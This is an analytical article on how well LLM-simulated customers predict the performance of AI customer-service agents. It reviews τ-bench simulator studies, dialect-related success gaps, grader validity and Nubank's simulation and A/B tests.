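The first row compares groups of participants with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, but almost 17 points below people. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Scores rose with capability among OpenAI's models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

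The transcripts show how the simulators fail to behave like human participants. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only those and took eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The participant kept replying that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a different booking.

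The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulators' cooperation, which is plausible, but they didn't vary cooperation on its own. In their closest test, on 50 tasks, they told one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

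Realistic behaviour doesn't guarantee accurate success rates. GPT-5.1 has a much higher index than Gemini 2.5 Flash but twice the calibration error, so a developer who used the index to choose between them for estimating success rates would choose the wrong one. Small differences in calibration error mean little, however. Two groups of people with identical success rates would show an error of about 0.08 or 0.09 by chance, because the difficulty groups contain only 33 tasks on average.

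The human baseline is also limited, because Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly or answered the survey carelessly. A company can't discard its careless customers, so its agent might do worse than 63.6%.

### Hard tasks, easier tasks and different speakers

Seshadri and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies testing the same agent with different simulated customers could therefore report scores about nine points apart.

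For the comparison with people, the team ran each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The agent's simulated success rate on these 18 tasks averaged 50%. With participants from the United States, it succeeded in 45.2% of conversations. Its success rate with these participants was 30.8% on the tasks it had always failed in simulation and 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

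The first of these results is partly an effect of how the team chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Some of the supposedly impossible tasks were probably just hard, and the same simulated customer might have succeeded on a second attempt. The choice of tasks can't explain the shortfall on the 60% tasks, because the average across all retail tasks was about 68%, so repeat runs should have drifted upwards. But the 60% comes from nine successes in 15 simulated runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 80%. Repeating the unchanged simulation on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the pattern is real. The team reran it only with an instruction to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level.

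The averages also differed between groups of participants. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap remained after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 of the AAVE speakers were in that age group. Differences between participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

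For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right because overestimates and underestimates at different difficulty levels cancelled out. The average error per difficulty level was 11.7 percentage points for this group and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The instruction to be less polite reduced the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4, so a prompt that suits one group of customers may misrepresent another.

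The two studies agree that simulated customers are too polite and that agents tend to do worse with real customers than with simulated ones. However, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers and people wrote messages of about the same length, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the simulators too wordy. The instructions may have contributed to this difference, since Seshadri and colleagues had every participant begin by giving an email address, which people might otherwise have left out.

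Neither study can show whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each study had human conversations with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their simulations with a second agent, and the order of five simulators stayed largely the same, but they had no human conversations with that agent.

### The pass mark and the customer's own verdict

Both studies used τ-bench's automatic grader to count successes. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the grader failed, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it passed. The grader passed 63.6% of conversations, so its results matched the participants' judgments in about 53% of them, roughly as often as if the two were unrelated.

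The grader may still be right when it disagrees with the participants. Someone who hears that an exchange has gone through may not notice that the refund went to the wrong card. Participants who strayed from their instructions could also be satisfied with a result that the grader rejects. In other cases, the agent may have been right to refuse a request. The grader passed 81% of the conversations in which participants said that company policy had prevented the task and the agent had explained this. A company needs both judgments because it wants correct refunds and satisfied customers.

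A language model cannot replace the survey of participants. On a three-option scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than participants did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

Simple text checks, like the one τ-bench uses for required information, can also pass wrong answers that contain the expected text. In Caban's example, a grader that looks for "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France would pass every answer stating that Paris is not the capital. He cites a comparison on another benchmark that measured agreement using κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A grader that searched for text scored 0.049 against human annotators and a small language model scored 0.567, while two annotators scored 0.835 against each other.

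### Does unreliability multiply?

Caban argues that the faults of agent tests compound. He gives each of three layers a validity between 0 and 1: *V*<sub>1</sub> for the tasks, *V*<sub>2</sub> for the simulated users or environment and *V*<sub>3</sub> for the grading. The validity of the whole test is then

*V*<sub>total</sub> ≤ *V*<sub>1</sub> × *V*<sub>2</sub> × *V*<sub>3</sub>.

If the layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the "valid signal", at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban bases this bound on an analogy with signals that degrade at every stage of transmission. He assumes that the layers fail independently, and he calls the bound conceptual, not a proved theorem.

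That assumption matters more than he allows. Suppose validity means the share of conversations that a layer handles correctly. If the simulated customer errs in 20% of conversations and the grader in 25%, and their errors are independent, both layers are right in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of conversations. If the grader errs in every conversation where the customer does, perhaps because both misread the same ambiguous instruction, both are right in 75%. If their errors never coincide, both are right in 55%. So the product is not an upper limit when the layers tend to err in the same conversations. Caban discusses only the opposite danger, that using one company's models in every layer could make the true validity lower than the estimates suggest.

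The formula also multiplies quantities of different kinds. By his definitions, *V*<sub>1</sub> is one minus the total variation between the test's tasks and an ideal set, *V*<sub>2</sub> is a correlation between simulated and real outcomes, and *V*<sub>3</sub> is a coefficient of agreement between graders. The bounds on errors in a chain of layers follow from stated limits on each layer's error, but no similar result relates these three numbers to the accuracy of a success rate. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that errors in different layers cancel.

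Caban has data for parts of the formula. He uses a *V*<sub>1</sub> of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks because a do-nothing agent passed 38% of tasks, but the 38% comes from the airline tasks. His *V*<sub>2</sub> of 0.88 or 0.80, depending on the speakers' dialect, is one minus Seshadri and colleagues' calibration error. That error is a difference between success rates that the automatic grader produced, so it isn't independent of the third layer.

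He gives no *V*<sub>3</sub>, and therefore no total, for any of the five benchmark configurations he examines. Most of them use a fixed rule as the only grader, so agreement between graders is undefined. He concludes that developers should report that the value is missing instead of inventing one. This advice is sound and doesn't depend on the formula. He also found, independently of the formula, that 26 of 55 papers on evaluation reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders, though he chose the papers partly to illustrate such problems.

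### Four versions of a bank's agent

Testing whether simulation ranks agents correctly requires several agents that have also served real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* reports such a test on four versions of Nubank's Card Delivery agent, which helps customers in Brazil with missing or replacement cards. For each version, the team compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. The simulated conversations came from Snowglobe, a product of Guardrails AI, which employs two of the paper's authors.

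A language model checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, such as mishandled card replacements or long-winded answers. The table gives the average failure rate and includes a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted directly to play the customer and the tools.

| Conversations | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
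| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
| Simpler simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the other two. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the real scores, which the paper calls high. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of versions is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed, was 0.67. This is weak evidence with only four versions, because a random order would have at most one wrong pair 17% of the time (4 of 24 orders). With six versions, the figure would be below 1%. The simpler simulator put the best version last, so a capable model with a reasonable prompt isn't necessarily adequate for ranking.

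Snowglobe reproduced the order of the versions' failure rates more accurately than the size of the differences between them. Between versions 1 and 4, the failure rate fell by 11.1 percentage points with real customers but by only 2.8 in Snowglobe. Between versions 2 and 4, it fell by 14.0 points with real customers and 25.3 in Snowglobe. The same language model graded both sets, so these comparisons don't measure the grader's errors.

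Snowglobe's simulated customers also wrote too much, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19 for real customers. When seven experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, all unlabelled, they correctly identified 42 of the real ones but mistook 15 of the simulated ones for real. The test covered only version 4 and left out the tool calls, so it did not assess whether the tools were realistic.

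In Snowglobe, the model that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls. If the simulated customer insists that a card never arrived, the model may also report the card as undelivered, whereas a real delivery record might show that it did arrive. Because the tools don't connect to real systems, an agent could pass every simulated conversation and still fail when a real address update takes too long.

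### What the live tests confirmed

Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader agent called Card Management. The team compared five versions by how often they unnecessarily transferred a customer to a human employee. The fifth did best, at 16.0%, compared with 22.4% for the first and 34.0% for the two worst. In a live A/B test against Card Delivery, the new agent increased by 4.9 percentage points the share of customers who completed their request without asking for a human. Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, rose by 36.69 points.

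The team then tested 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations to find a replacement for the agent's language model, and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In a second A/B test, this model raised the share of requests completed without a human by another 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

These tests show that the chosen agents were improvements, not that the simulator was accurate. The simulations compared the fifth version of Card Management with the first, while the first A/B test compared the new agent with Card Delivery, so it couldn't confirm the predicted drop in unnecessary transfers. The second test matched its simulation more closely, but the team changed the new model's instructions after the model failed the simulation's check on retrieving card information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the old model.

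Nubank also doesn't report live results for the versions it rejected. If some of them would have done as well, the simulator may have added little to the developers' own judgement. Giving a few rejected versions to a small, random share of customers would test this, but those customers would get agents that the company expects to be worse.

### Screening, ranking or predicting

The evidence best supports using simulated conversations to screen out bad candidate agents. Nubank's simulations revealed failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the component that reads tool calls. Such faults appear no matter how polite the simulated customer is. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because cooperative customers and simulated tools remove many of the difficulties of real conversations.

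Simulation may also correctly rank agents that differ greatly, but Nubank's four versions are too few to establish this, and they don't support using simulation to choose between close competitors. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the order holds. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes using Kendall's τ to compare simulated rankings with a reference ranking. In the paper's own use of this method, the same language model labels both the simulated and the real users' reactions, so a bias in that model could make the rankings agree.

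None of these studies supports taking a success rate directly from simulation. Even a simulator that gets the average success rate right can be wrong about hard tasks or particular groups of customers. A company that needs a reliable success rate has to measure it with its own customers or correct the simulated rate with paired conversations.
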